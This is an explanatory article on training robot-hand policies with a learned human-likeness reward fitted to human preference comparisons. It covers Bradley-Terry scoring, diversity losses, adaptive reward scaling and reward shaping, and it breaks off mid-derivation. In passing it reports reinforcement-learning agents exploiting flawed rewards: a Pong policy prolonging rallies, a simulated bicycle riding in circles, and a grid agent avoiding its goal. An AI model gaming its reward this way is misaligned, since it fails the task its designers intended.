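# Adding a learned human-likeness reward to a robot's task reward

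## Why task rewards produce unnatural motion, and what preference labels add

A robot hand can catch a ball or unscrew a bottle cap with its fingers twisted around one another, or stretched back further than a person would normally hold them. This tends to happen when the hand's controller is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score, and the score mostly measures whether the hand completed the task. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), Ding, Chen and colleagues show such poses in simulations of the Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand modelled on a human one. To make the motion more natural, they ask people which of two motions looks more human-like, train one network to predict the answers, and add that network's score to the reward of every task. They argue that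 people near a strangely moving robot may feel unsafe and doubt its competence, and they expect human-like movement to use less energy and be easier on the joints.

### What the task reward leaves open

In reinforcement learning the controller is a *policy*: a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses at each moment to its next action. After each action the policy receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy's *return* is the total reward it can expect over time, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

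J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E is the average over all randomness in the policy and its environment. Training searches for the policy with the highest return. Ding and colleagues set γ to 0.96 for all but one of their training tasks, so a reward 17 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. Discounting favours policies that finish early, whether or not they move gracefully.

The reward for their catching tasks has two parts. The main part is exp[−0.2(αd + θ)], where d is the distance between the object and its target position, θ is the difference in orientation, and α is a constant that balances the two. It equals 1 when the object matches its target position and orientation, and falls towards 0 as the object moves away from them. The other part is a penalty on the sum of the squared actions. Each hand has 24 joints, 20 of them directly driven, but the main part doesn't include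 finger positions, so two policies that move the object in the same way get the same main reward. Only the penalty can differ between them, and it depends only on the size of the actions. Once a ball has left the throwing hand, that hand's fingers can't change where it lands, so they may cross or splay with almost no loss of reward.

The same gap appears in whole-body movement. *FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi et al., 2026) points out that a tennis robot can be rewarded for where the ball lands, which leaves the approach, swing preparation and follow-through unspecified.

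When the task reward leaves a hand's motion undetermined, the motion probably won't turn out natural by chance, because people use only a small part of what a hand could do. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, review evidence that the muscles of the hand work in coordinated groups called synergies. They cite a 2012 study by Ben Amor and colleagues in which five dimensions were enough to represent the relevant grasping movements. A policy that varies 20 joint commands can produce many motions outside those five dimensions.

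Outcome rewards do not always produce unnatural motion, however. Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026), in *Lambda-Hold Control*, trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles to sprint, using a reward that rose with forward speed and fell with sideways drift. A human-like sprint emerged within about an hour of training. Their policy set a threshold length for each muscle, and a rule modelled on the stretch reflex converted that threshold into muscle excitation. The motion therefore looked natural because of the simulated anatomy and the reflex rule, and perhaps also because of the task, since there are presumably fewer ways to run as fast as possible than to catch a ball. A motor-driven hand has no muscles or reflexes to constrain its motion in this way.

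Most of the experiments on this question, including Ding and colleagues', train their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, then adjusts the network over several passes through that batch. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The *advantage*, A, is how much better than expected an action turned out. If ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20 per cent in one update does not increase the objective further. This limit matters because the batch came from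 the old policy and becomes unreliable for improving the new one once the two differ greatly. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the change. PPO reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward and has no separate mechanism that favours natural movement.

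### Penalties, recordings and labels

Engineers can try to make motion look better by adding penalties on torque, energy or abrupt changes of command to the reward. They then have to know which physical quantities go with natural movement and find a weight for each. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) notes that reward shaping takes domain expertise and significant engineering effort for walking humanoids, whose many joints allow many asymmetric or unstable gaits. Penalties can also suppress movements the task needs. According to *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of whole-body humanoid control, effort and smoothness terms encourage conservative control that suits the hardware, but they bias the policy towards low-effort, slowly changing actions. This bias is a handicap when the robot must shift momentum quickly, as it probably must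 when throwing or catching.

Another approach is to record a person doing the task and reward the robot for following the recording. This requires equipment to track the person and *retargeting*, which converts human motion to a body with different proportions and joints. In a comparison they call "not rigorously quantified", Ding and colleagues estimate that a demonstration takes minutes of an expert's time and a lot of engineering work, while a preference label takes 10 to 20 seconds of almost anyone's time.

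The comparison is somewhat out of date, because *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (Feng, Leung and colleagues, 2026) used only one human demonstration per task to train policies that worked scissors and turned a screwdriver on real robot hands. The method still needs the pose of hand and object at every time step, a retargeting procedure that preserves the contacts between them, and a new demonstration for each new task. A motion prior, which learns a score for natural movement from recorded motion, removes the need to follow one particular clip. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) raises another weakness of demonstrations, which is that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

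Preference labels demand the least skill, because a person just watches two motions and picks one. *HumanTracker* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid motion, argues that comparisons help when people can recognise quality more easily than researchers can express it as a formula. Human-likeness seems to fit that description well. The drawback is the number of labels needed. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), on fitting a four-legged robot's gait to its user, warns that hundreds of queries may tire the user and discourage further adjustment. Using a single scorer for many tasks spreads the labelling work across them.

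Labels also miss whatever a video does not show. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues removed the standard torque penalties from their simulated robot tasks because a human supervisor cannot see torque directly. Since raters never judge energy use itself, rewarding human-like motion will save energy only if such motion also tends to use less of it.

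### From a choice to a score

A label records a choice, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual link between them is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each motion a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of a person choosing motion A over motion B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

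P(A over B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose the reward model, the network that scores the motions, gives A 1.5 and B 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. Equal scores would give 50 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

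Training the reward model involves comparing these predictions with the labels. The loss for each pair is −log P(chosen over rejected), using the natural logarithm. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Each training step widens the gap in favour of the chosen motion, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the other choice. That probability is 0.27 for the expected answer and 0.73 for the surprising one, so the surprising answer has a larger effect.

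The plain formula implies that raters almost never err when the difference in quality is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, which caps any predicted probability at 95 per cent.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and the labels do not determine the zero point of the scale. This is one reason why Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. Adding the score to a task reward raises a harder problem. A difference of 1 means that raters would choose the higher-scoring motion about 73 per cent of the time, but the labels do not show how many dropped balls a better-looking throw is worth, so the designer has to decide.

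### From ranked demonstrations to deep networks

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two independent papers from 2011, one by Akrour and colleagues and one by Cheng and colleagues. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wrote *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) with robot swarms in mind. An engineer may know what the swarm should accomplish without knowing what each robot should do, and so can't write a reward for an individual robot or demonstrate its behavior. The engineer can still say which of two attempts went better.

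The robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the program updated its estimate of what the expert valued. The robot then used that estimate to search for the next policy to show. The estimate scored each attempt as a weighted sum of the shares of time the robot spent in a set of recurring sensor and motor states. The method replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with a ranking rule that penalised the estimate unless the preferred attempt outscored the other by a fixed margin. In a simulated maze, with a program standing in for the expert, the robot reached its target after 39 demonstrations on average. A search that used only the expert's rankings needed 140.

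*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) improved how demonstrations were chosen for ranking, selecting each new one by its expected usefulness given the rankings so far. About two dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems.

Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. They replaced the weighted sum with neural networks trained on the Bradley-Terry loss and showed raters clips of one to two seconds instead of whole attempts. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. Labels from people were usually only slightly less effective than labels computed from the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to perform repeated backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and it is hard to write a reward for that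 behaviour by hand.

The timing of the labels also mattered. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true objective, and policies that maximised it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies.

### Defining a task and adjusting a movement

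Christiano and colleagues used human feedback "to define the task". Their policies received no other reward, so the labels had to convey everything the robot should accomplish. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods like this, where human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective, and exclude methods where it supplements an existing objective. Ding and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it falls outside the survey because a hand-written task reward specifies where the ball should go, and the reward model scores only how the robot gets it there.

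If a reward model is the whole objective and learns the wrong pattern from its labels, the policy learns the wrong task. If the model's score is only one term among others, the robot still earns task reward for a catch even when the score is wrong. However, the terms can conflict, and a policy may increase one by lowering the other. These two uses can overlap in practice. For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, Christiano and colleagues asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright". This instruction about posture also helped with the task, and the human labels clearly outperformed the synthetic ones.

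From here on, a *task-agnostic* reward model means a single scorer that serves every task and receives no information about which task the robot is doing. A movement that looks natural in one task may still look less natural in another. Ding and colleagues defend the design by treating human-likeness as an approximation to general principles, such as low energy use, low friction and respect for joint limits, that hold whatever the hand is doing. Cheng and colleagues, however, note that a well-formed tennis swing at the wrong moment is natural but does not land the ball at the target, so they include information about the task in the inputs to their own motion score.

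*Calibration* here means adjusting how a policy moves while the task reward still defines what it should achieve. Ding and colleagues use the word this way when they write of "calibrating the robot behavior". In statistics, calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. One could also check a Bradley-Terry model for this property, but a reward model that is poorly calibrated in the statistical sense can still calibrate a policy's movement.

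## How the reward model is trained and added to the task reward

Ding and colleagues train the policies, label the resulting motions, fit the reward model, and train the policies again, in a loop of four rounds. Later labels therefore cover motions that earlier reward models helped shape.

### The hands and the tasks

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the tasks as a benchmark called Bi-DexHands. It has 20 simulated tasks, nearly all for a pair of Shadow Hands, such as passing an object across, opening a door, pulling the cap off a pen and stacking blocks. The researchers matched the tasks to the ages when children can do something similar. Babies push a block at five or six months, toddlers unscrew a lid at about 30 months, and four-year-olds catch a large ball most of the time. Only some adults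 can throw two objects between their hands at once. The simulator runs 2,048 copies of a task in parallel on one graphics card, at more than 30,000 frames a second, which is fast enough to make training hundreds of policies practical.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Skill-Adaptive Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Policies* (2026) reports experiments on six of its tasks. These tasks have no public demonstration dataset, so the researchers trained a policy with PPO and recorded its behavior as demonstrations.

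According to Shadow Robot's *Shadow Dexterous Hand Technical Specification* (2025), the last two joints of each finger on the physical hand are coupled, as in a human finger, so the fingertip joint never bends further than the middle one. This coupling mechanically prevents some unnatural poses but still allows the ones Ding and colleagues object to, because each knuckle can bend 15 degrees backwards and neighbouring fingers can each swing 20 degrees sideways towards one another.

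In 18 of the 20 tasks, the policy also moves and turns the base of each hand, as an arm would. It then outputs 52 numbers at every step: for each hand, 20 joint commands and six base movements. It receives up to 446 numbers, including the object's position and motion.

Ding and colleagues train a separate policy for each task and share only the reward model across tasks. A shared policy would probably have failed. When Chen and colleagues trained one policy on all 20 tasks, its average reward was 8.9, compared with 32.5 for policies that each learned a single task.

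### Training policies that move differently

A comparison teaches the reward model nothing if the two motions look the same. For each task Ding and colleagues train ten policies from different random starting points, but they warn that random starts alone tend to produce one way of moving, or very few. They therefore train the policies one after another and add a *diversity loss*, which pushes each new policy away from the set S of policies already trained:

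diversity loss = (1/|S|) Σᵢ E[ −1 / (1 + log πᵢ(a|s)) ]

Here πᵢ(a|s) is the probability that earlier policy i assigns to action a in state s, and E averages over the actions of the new policy. The new policy is trained to lower this loss while also earning task reward. If an earlier policy gives an action a log probability of −2, the loss is 1; at −5 it is 0.25, and at −20 about 0.05. Choosing actions that earlier policies would rarely choose therefore lowers the loss, but once those actions are already very unlikely, choosing even less likely ones lowers it little further. This probably helps to stop new policies from doing the task worse just to differ from earlier ones.

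The formula is undefined when the log probability is −1, because the denominator is zero. Robot commands are continuous, so the probabilities are densities, which can exceed 1, and log values above −1 can occur. As the log value rises past −1, the loss jumps from a very large positive number to a very large negative one. An implementation would need to guard against this.

Ding and colleagues tested the loss on three tasks: handing an object over, uncapping a pen, and catching an object thrown from an upright hand. They compared it with plain PPO and with an *entropy bonus*, which rewards a policy for keeping its own choices random. They trained ten policies per task with each method and recorded ten motions from each policy. They measured diversity as the average distance between recordings from different policies.

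| Task | No bonus: success, distance | Entropy bonus: success, distance | Diversity loss: success, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over | 85.4%, 53.0 | 77.3%, 55.0 | 85.2%, 58.7 |
| Uncapping a pen | 74.8%, 77.9 | 70.4%, 75.9 | 89.3%, 78.4 |
| Catching from an upright hand | 76.2%, 53.8 | 65.4%, 54.7 | 81.3%, 57.3 |

The diversity loss gave the largest distance on every task, but the gain over plain PPO was modest, at about 11 per cent for handing over, 7 per cent for catching and under 1 per cent for the pen. The apparent gains in success rate are hard to trust because the rates varied between policies with standard deviations of 23 to 39 percentage points, but the loss did not seem to harm task performance. Distance also doesn't measure whether any of the varied motions look human, and the raters need some that do.

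### Recording and labelling

In the first round, each policy trained for 20,000 episodes (attempts at the task). Ding and colleagues checked copies of each policy saved every 1,000 episodes and kept those that completed the task. They made five recordings of each copy, about 12,300 in all. Filtering for success matters because a rater who sees a hand drop the ball may judge it less human-like for that reason alone. After reviewing the videos, they discarded three tasks that were too hard for the policies (swinging a cup, handling a kettle, and closing a door that opens outward), which left 17.

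Five people labelled the comparisons. Each comparison showed two videos of the same task side by side, and the rater answered "Left" or "Right" to pick the more human-like one, or "Not Sure". Each answer took 10 to 20 seconds, so a round of 1,000 comparisons took three to six hours in total, or roughly an hour per person.

The labels come to only about 59 comparisons per task in each round, and fewer than 250 per task over all four rounds, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 700 per task for robots with far fewer joints. The method therefore depends on labels from one task helping the reward model judge the others.

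The number of usable labels may be even smaller. The training loss requires a winner and a loser, so there is no obvious way to use "Not Sure" answers in it, and Ding and colleagues do not explain whether they dropped those answers or used them otherwise. In their later evaluations, which used the same people and interface, about half or more of the answers were "Not Sure". If the same was true of the training comparisons, each round produced only about 500 clear preferences.

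### From whole motions to short windows

The raters watched each attempt from start to finish. Christiano and colleagues had used short clips, which are quicker to judge, but Ding and colleagues argue that their own tasks are already short, at 20 to 600 steps, and that cutting them up would make it harder for raters to give a useful answer. The reward model still has to produce a score at every step during policy training, so Ding and colleagues slide an eight-step window over each recording and treat each position as a separate sample. They say the window covers about 0.33 seconds of video, but Chen and colleagues write that policies in the benchmark act 30 times a second, which would make eight steps 0.27 seconds.

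A recording of T steps contains T − 7 eight-step windows, so 1,000 answers become 100,000 to 200,000 labelled samples. The number of samples greatly overstates the amount of human information, because neighbouring windows share seven of their eight steps and all the windows from a recording take their label from the same answer. A recording of 600 steps also supplies 593 windows, while one of 20 steps supplies only 13, so slow tasks will dominate the training data unless the sampling corrects for length.

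Each window gets the label of its whole recording, even if nothing in that window influenced the rater. Suppose a rater rejects a throw because the fingers cross after the ball has left the hand. The windows before the release may look just like those in the preferred throw, but they are still labeled as less human-like.

Many of these errors cancel out. Suppose crossed fingers appear in 30 per cent of the windows from rejected motions and 10 per cent of those from preferred ones, all other windows look alike, and training pairs the windows at random. In 27 per cent of pairs (0.9 × 0.3), the preferred window is ordinary and the rejected one has crossed fingers. In 7 per cent (0.1 × 0.7), the preferred window has crossed fingers and the rejected one is ordinary. In the remaining 66 per cent, both windows are of the same kind, and these pairs have no effect on average. The Bradley-Terry loss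 is then smallest when ordinary windows score higher than crossed ones by log(27/7), or about 1.35. The model can thus learn which poses raters dislike without labels marking where they occur. But it will also penalise anything else that is more common in rejected recordings, whether or not the raters cared about it.

More commonly, the reward model scores each step separately, and only the total over a segment has to predict the rater's choice. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) explain in *PAWS* that this can go wrong because many ways of dividing the credit among the steps give the same total and so fit the labels equally well. The policy then learns from whichever division the reward model happened to reach. They attribute much of the problem to training the reward model on whole segments but then using it to score single steps. When they used it to score segments like those it had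 trained on, its predictions improved substantially.

Ding and colleagues avoid that mismatch because their model scores eight-step windows both in training and in use, but some of those windows are mislabelled. Asking raters about shorter clips would reduce the mislabelling. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges the same trade-off, noting that preferences over full trajectories make it harder to tell which part earned the preference. For hand motion, it isn't clear whether shorter or longer clips are better, because a third of a second of finger movement may be too little for a person to judge.

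### What the reward model receives

For each of the eight steps in the window, the reward model receives the 24 joint angles of one hand and the 20 commands sent to its driven joints, for a total of 352 inputs. These pass through five layers of 512, 512, 512, 128 and 32 units to a single output, the score. The network has about 776,000 adjustable parameters, which is a lot for 1,000 answers a round. Ding and colleagues also train it for 50,000 passes through the data, although the learning rate keeps halving, so the later passes should change little. With so many parameters, the network could partly memorise individual recordings instead of learning general features of human-like movement.

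The reward model's inputs leave out joint speeds and forces, but it can infer speeds from successive joint angles. It may also infer something about force, because each command is a target angle and the controller pushes harder the further a joint is from its target. A lasting gap between the commanded and actual angles therefore suggests that something is resisting the finger.

The reward model's input leaves out the object, the movement of the hand's base, and the other hand, all of which the raters see in the video. If raters prefer one throw to another because the whole hand swings smoothly, the model can only learn to reward whatever the fingers were doing at the time. Ding and colleagues assume that human-likeness in these tasks depends mainly on how the fingers move relative to the hand. This is plausible for the faults they mark in their pictures, such as twisted fingers and overstretched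 hands, which are visible in a single frame. It seems less plausible for catching, where looking natural depends largely on timing the hand's movement to the ball's flight.

The short window also hides any behavior that lasts longer than about a third of a second. Shadow Robot gives 1.0 Hz as a typical frequency for full-range joint movement on the real hand, so bending a finger fully and straightening it again takes about a second, roughly three times the length of the window. A long hesitation before a grasp, or a pointless second attempt, could look ordinary in every window.

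These omissions make the reward model task-agnostic. The information about objects ranges from 16 numbers for the bottle cap to 48 for catching two objects, whereas joint angles and commands have the same format and meaning in every task. The left hand is a mirror image of the right, so one network can score either hand. It can also score a task that none of the raters saw, as long as the robot uses the same type of hand. The score may still depend indirectly on the task, since unscrewing a cap and throwing a ball involve different finger movements, but the same finger movement always gets the same score, whether the object is a pen or a door handle.

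A reward model shared across tasks can still be told which task the robot is doing. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, also trains a single reward model on data from all its tasks, so that lessons about grasp quality, smoothness and safety carry over, but its model is a vision–language network that receives the task instruction along with video frames. The method needs only 100 preference labels, which it uses to choose among scores that another model has already generated. Its raters judged task completion and quality of movement together, so the resulting score covers both. Ding and colleagues' design keeps the two separate and uses a much smaller network, but it ignores context.

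### The range of the score

The last step in the network is the Tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Two windows can therefore differ by at most 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the highest probability the model can give to one window beating another is

1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

Even if every rater would agree about a pair, the model can't predict agreement above 88 per cent, so its loss on that pair can't fall below 0.13. Christiano and colleagues also capped the predicted probability, at 95 per cent, by allowing for random answers, but they didn't limit the difference between the scores.

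The bound might not matter much for accuracy, because inherited labels are noisy and noise shrinks the best-fitting gap (to 1.35 in the crossed-finger example). It probably affects policy training more. No motion, however odd, can earn more than 1 point per window, which limits what a policy can gain by exploiting the model's mistakes. But a grotesque pose and a clumsy one may both score close to −1, in which case the policy gets almost no reward for moving from the grotesque pose to the clumsy one.

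### Adding the score to the task reward

At each step of further training, the policy receives the combined reward:

combined reward = r_task + α · c · r_HF

Here r_task is the task reward, and r_HF is the reward model's score for the latest window ("HF" stands for human feedback). The designer chooses the constant weight α. The adaptive scale c is the absolute value of the average task reward, which the program tracks during training.

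The adaptive scale is there because the tasks pay very different amounts. Leaving aside the penalty on actions, a catching task pays at most 1 per step, and catching two objects pays at most 2. For lifting a pot, Chen and colleagues use

r_task = 0.2 − d_left − d_right + 3 × (0.985 − d_target)

where d_left and d_right are the distances from each hand to its handle, and d_target is the distance from the pot to its target. With both hands on the handles and the pot in place, this comes to about 3.2. A fixed human-likeness term would then carry about a third of the relative weight that it has in a well-executed catch.

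The absolute value also matters because the pot reward can be negative. For example, the reward is about −0.85 when each hand is 0.5 units from its handle and the pot is 1 unit from its target. Multiplying the human-likeness score by a negative average would reward the policy for looking less human. The absolute value prevents this, but the human-likeness term is still close to zero whenever the average task reward is close to zero. A policy that improves from negative to positive task reward would therefore go through a period of training with almost no reward for looking human.

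Ding and colleagues give α = 0.2 for an experiment comparing training objectives. With that value and a score between −1 and 1, the human-likeness term for one hand cannot exceed 0.2c, a fifth of the average task reward. If a catching policy earns 0.5 per step on average, the term lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so moving from the least to the most human-like motion would add at most 0.2 per step. Whether that changes the policy's behaviour depends on how much task reward the robot would lose by moving more naturally.

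Most of the tasks use two hands, and the reward model scores each hand separately. This produces two scores per step, but the formula contains only one, and Ding and colleagues give no rule for combining them. At α = 0.2, the largest possible term is 0.4c if they add the scores and 0.2c if they average them, so anyone repeating the work would have to guess which. Adding or averaging would also let a graceful hand make up for a contorted one, whereas using the lower score would not.

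### Repeating the loop

After the first round, the policies start from their saved versions and train for 5,000 more episodes on the combined reward, still with the diversity loss. This produces about 4,100 new recordings, and the raters judge another 1,000 pairs of them. The next reward model starts from the previous model's parameters and trains on all the labels collected so far.

The reward model needs new labels because it is reliable only for motions like those it was trained on. As the policies are trained toward higher scores, they start to move in ways that no rater has judged, and the model's scores for those motions are partly guesses, as in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment.

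Ding and colleagues also check whether the reward model agrees with the raters. For ten sets of policies, they compare the model's average score with a human preference score that counts each win as +1 and each loss as −1 and ignores "Not Sure" answers. The two scores broadly agree on two example tasks. The model's averages cover all the recordings, presumably including those it was trained on, so the comparison tests how well the model fits the raters' choices more than how well it would predict new ones.

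More rounds do not help if the policies never produce a human-like motion. This happened with the cup-swinging task, one of the three they discarded. Even with a specified starting grasp and an elaborate task reward, none of the varied policies moved in a human-like way, so the raters had no good example to prefer.

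## What the policy optimises once the term is added

A policy's return is a discounted sum of rewards, so a term added to the reward at every step adds a matching term to the return. Let T be the average task reward per step and H the average human-likeness score per step, both with the usual discounting. If the scale c stays fixed and every episode has the same length, training on the combined reward amounts to searching for the policy with the largest value of

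T + wH, where w = α · c

The weight w sets how much task reward the policy can trade for each point of human-likeness. At w = 0.2, a change of movement that gains 1 point of human-likeness raises the total reward if it lowers the task reward by less than 0.2 points.

### Three ways of throwing

Suppose c = 1, so w = α, and the robot can learn only three ways of throwing a ball. Policy A is the most accurate but moves awkwardly, C moves most naturally but often misses, and B lies between them. The last three columns show T + wH at different weights.

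| Policy | T | H | w = 0.02 | w = 0.2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | −0.4 | 0.992 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.95 | +0.5 | 0.960 | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.60 | +0.9 | 0.618 | 0.78 | 1.50 |

B scores higher than A when 0.95 + 0.5w exceeds 1.00 − 0.4w, which happens when w is above 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. C overtakes B when w is above 0.35/0.4 = 0.875. B is the best policy between those two weights, so weights of 0.1 and 0.8 would produce the same throw. The range is this wide because, in this example, moving from A to B adds 0.9 points of human-likeness and loses 0.05 points of task reward, while moving from B to C adds only 0.4 points and loses another 0.35. Real policies can vary continuously, so changing the weight would more often alter the motion slightly than switch it outright.

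Sometimes a more human-like motion barely reduces the task reward, as with the throwing hand's fingers after the ball is released. In such cases, if the human-likeness term's weight is large enough to outweigh the small penalty on actions, the best policy is the one the reward model scores highest.

### Compromises that a weighted sum can miss

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use these definitions in *One Policy, Many Styles* for humanoid robots whose walking style a user can adjust. Their reward is similar in structure to Ding and colleagues', with a fixed weight on the task and adjustable weights on five aspects of style, such as arm swing and smoothness.

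If w is positive, the policy with the largest weighted sum is on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a larger sum. But a policy can be on the front without having the largest sum at any weight. A fourth policy, D, with T = 0.80 and H = 0.60, would be more human-like than B and more accurate than C, so nothing would dominate it. Its sum would exceed B's only when w is above 1.5, and C's only when w is below 0.67. No weight satisfies both conditions, so training on the combined reward would never select D.

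Whether such gaps exist depends on which policies are available. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Expected return is linear in these frequencies. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable frequencies are exactly the weighted averages of those that deterministic policies produce. So some randomised policy matches the average scores of a robot that uses throw B four times in seven and throw C otherwise. It would score T = 0.80 and H = 0.67, so it dominates D. The full set of randomised policies therefore has no such gaps, although even at w = 0.875 this policy only ties with B and C.

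A weighted sum can still miss good policies if the robot must act deterministically or if its network can't represent the mixture. PPO policies for continuous commands usually draw each action from a single bell-shaped distribution, which cannot reproduce two very different throws. A designer who wants a moderately graceful throw every time may not want a robot that alternates between two others anyway. The designer can instead set a minimum task reward and maximise human-likeness among the policies that meet it. With a minimum of 0.80, that rule would select D from the four policies.

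### A weight that depends on performance

So far c has been fixed, but in Ding and colleagues' method it varies with the size of the average task reward, so the same α can work for tasks whose rewards are on different scales.

The drawback is that the policy no longer has one fixed objective. Each update uses the current weight c, and the updated policy changes the next value of c. Training can settle only on a policy that is still the best at the weight its own task reward produces. With α = 0.2, policy B has an average task reward of 0.95 and so a weight of 0.19, at which B is still the best of A, B and C. With α = 1, B produces a weight of 0.95, at which C is best, but C produces a weight of only 0.60, at which B is best again. Training might alternate between the two or settle on a policy between them. In this example the problem arises for α between about 0.92 and 1.46, far above the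 0.2 that Ding and colleagues used.

The weight on the human-likeness term can also move in the wrong direction. As the average task reward climbs from negative to positive, the weight falls almost to zero and then rises again. If the policy has settled into an awkward technique by then, the term has to undo it.

A more serious difficulty is that c depends on where the engineer put the zero of the task reward. In episodes of fixed length, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best at the task, but it does change c. Take the three throwing policies again, with α = 0.4:

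| Constant added to every task reward | Policy on which training can settle | Weight w at that policy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | A | 0.02 |
| 0 | B | 0.38 |
| +2 | C | 1.04 |

The task and the labels are the same in all three rows, but the resulting throw ranges from the most awkward to the least accurate.

The Bi-DexHands rewards contain such constants. A perfect lift of the pot, for instance, earns about 3.2 per step, all of it from the constants. Without them, a perfect lift would earn zero, and the human-likeness term would shrink toward zero as the policy approached a perfect lift. Scaling by the spread of the task reward instead of its average would remove this dependence on the constants, because adding a constant does not change the spread. But the spread might shrink as the policy became more consistent, so that choice would need checking too.

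### The zero point of the human-likeness score

The human-likeness score has an arbitrary zero as well, since the labels fit equally well if every score rises by a constant b. Over an episode of N steps, this shift adds

w · b · (1 + γ + … + γᴺ⁻¹) = w · b · (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ)

to the return. If every episode has the same length, every policy gets the same addition and the choice between them does not change. If episodes can end early, a positive b becomes a bonus for each extra step and a negative b becomes a charge. With γ = 0.96, an episode of 20 steps adds about 14wb and one of 100 steps adds about 24.6wb.

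*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that moves through a grid and loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to every reward turns the loss into a gain of 1 point per step, and the best policy now avoids the goal forever. Under the usual model of preferences, comparisons between segments of equal length are the same in both cases. Knox and colleagues write that this problem arose "dramatically" in their experiments, and they suspect it partly explains why researchers so often force every episode to the same length.

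For robot hands, the effect of a shift would depend on what ends an episode. A bonus per step encourages the robot to hold on to the object if dropping it ends the episode, but to delay finishing if completing the task does. Because the same reward model is used for every task, the same zero point could help in one task and hurt in another.

Two features of Ding and colleagues' design limit the damage. The Tanh output keeps scores between −1 and 1, which limits how far they can shift. If ordinary windows score 1.35 above windows with crossed fingers, for example, the two scores could lie anywhere from (0.35, −1) to (1, −0.35), a range of 0.65. The adaptive scale also keeps the whole term in proportion to the average task reward. At α = 0.2, a shift of 0.65 equals 13 per cent of the average task reward per step, for one hand. A task reward that is positive at most steps already favours longer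 episodes, and one that is negative favours shorter ones. A shift of this size could weaken either tendency but would not normally reverse it. A learned score with no bound and a fixed weight would lack this protection.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) recentre each reward model so that the starting policy scores zero on average, which makes different models comparable. For a robot, this would also give the human-likeness term a definite zero point, so that it rewards moving more naturally than the starting policy and penalises moving less naturally.

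### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Engineers often add rewards to help a policy learn faster, but these rewards can also change what it learns. Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

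Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions avoid this problem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the robot moves from s to s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The theorem states that a policy is optimal with this addition if and only if it is optimal without it. To see why, consider three steps through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Their discounted additions are

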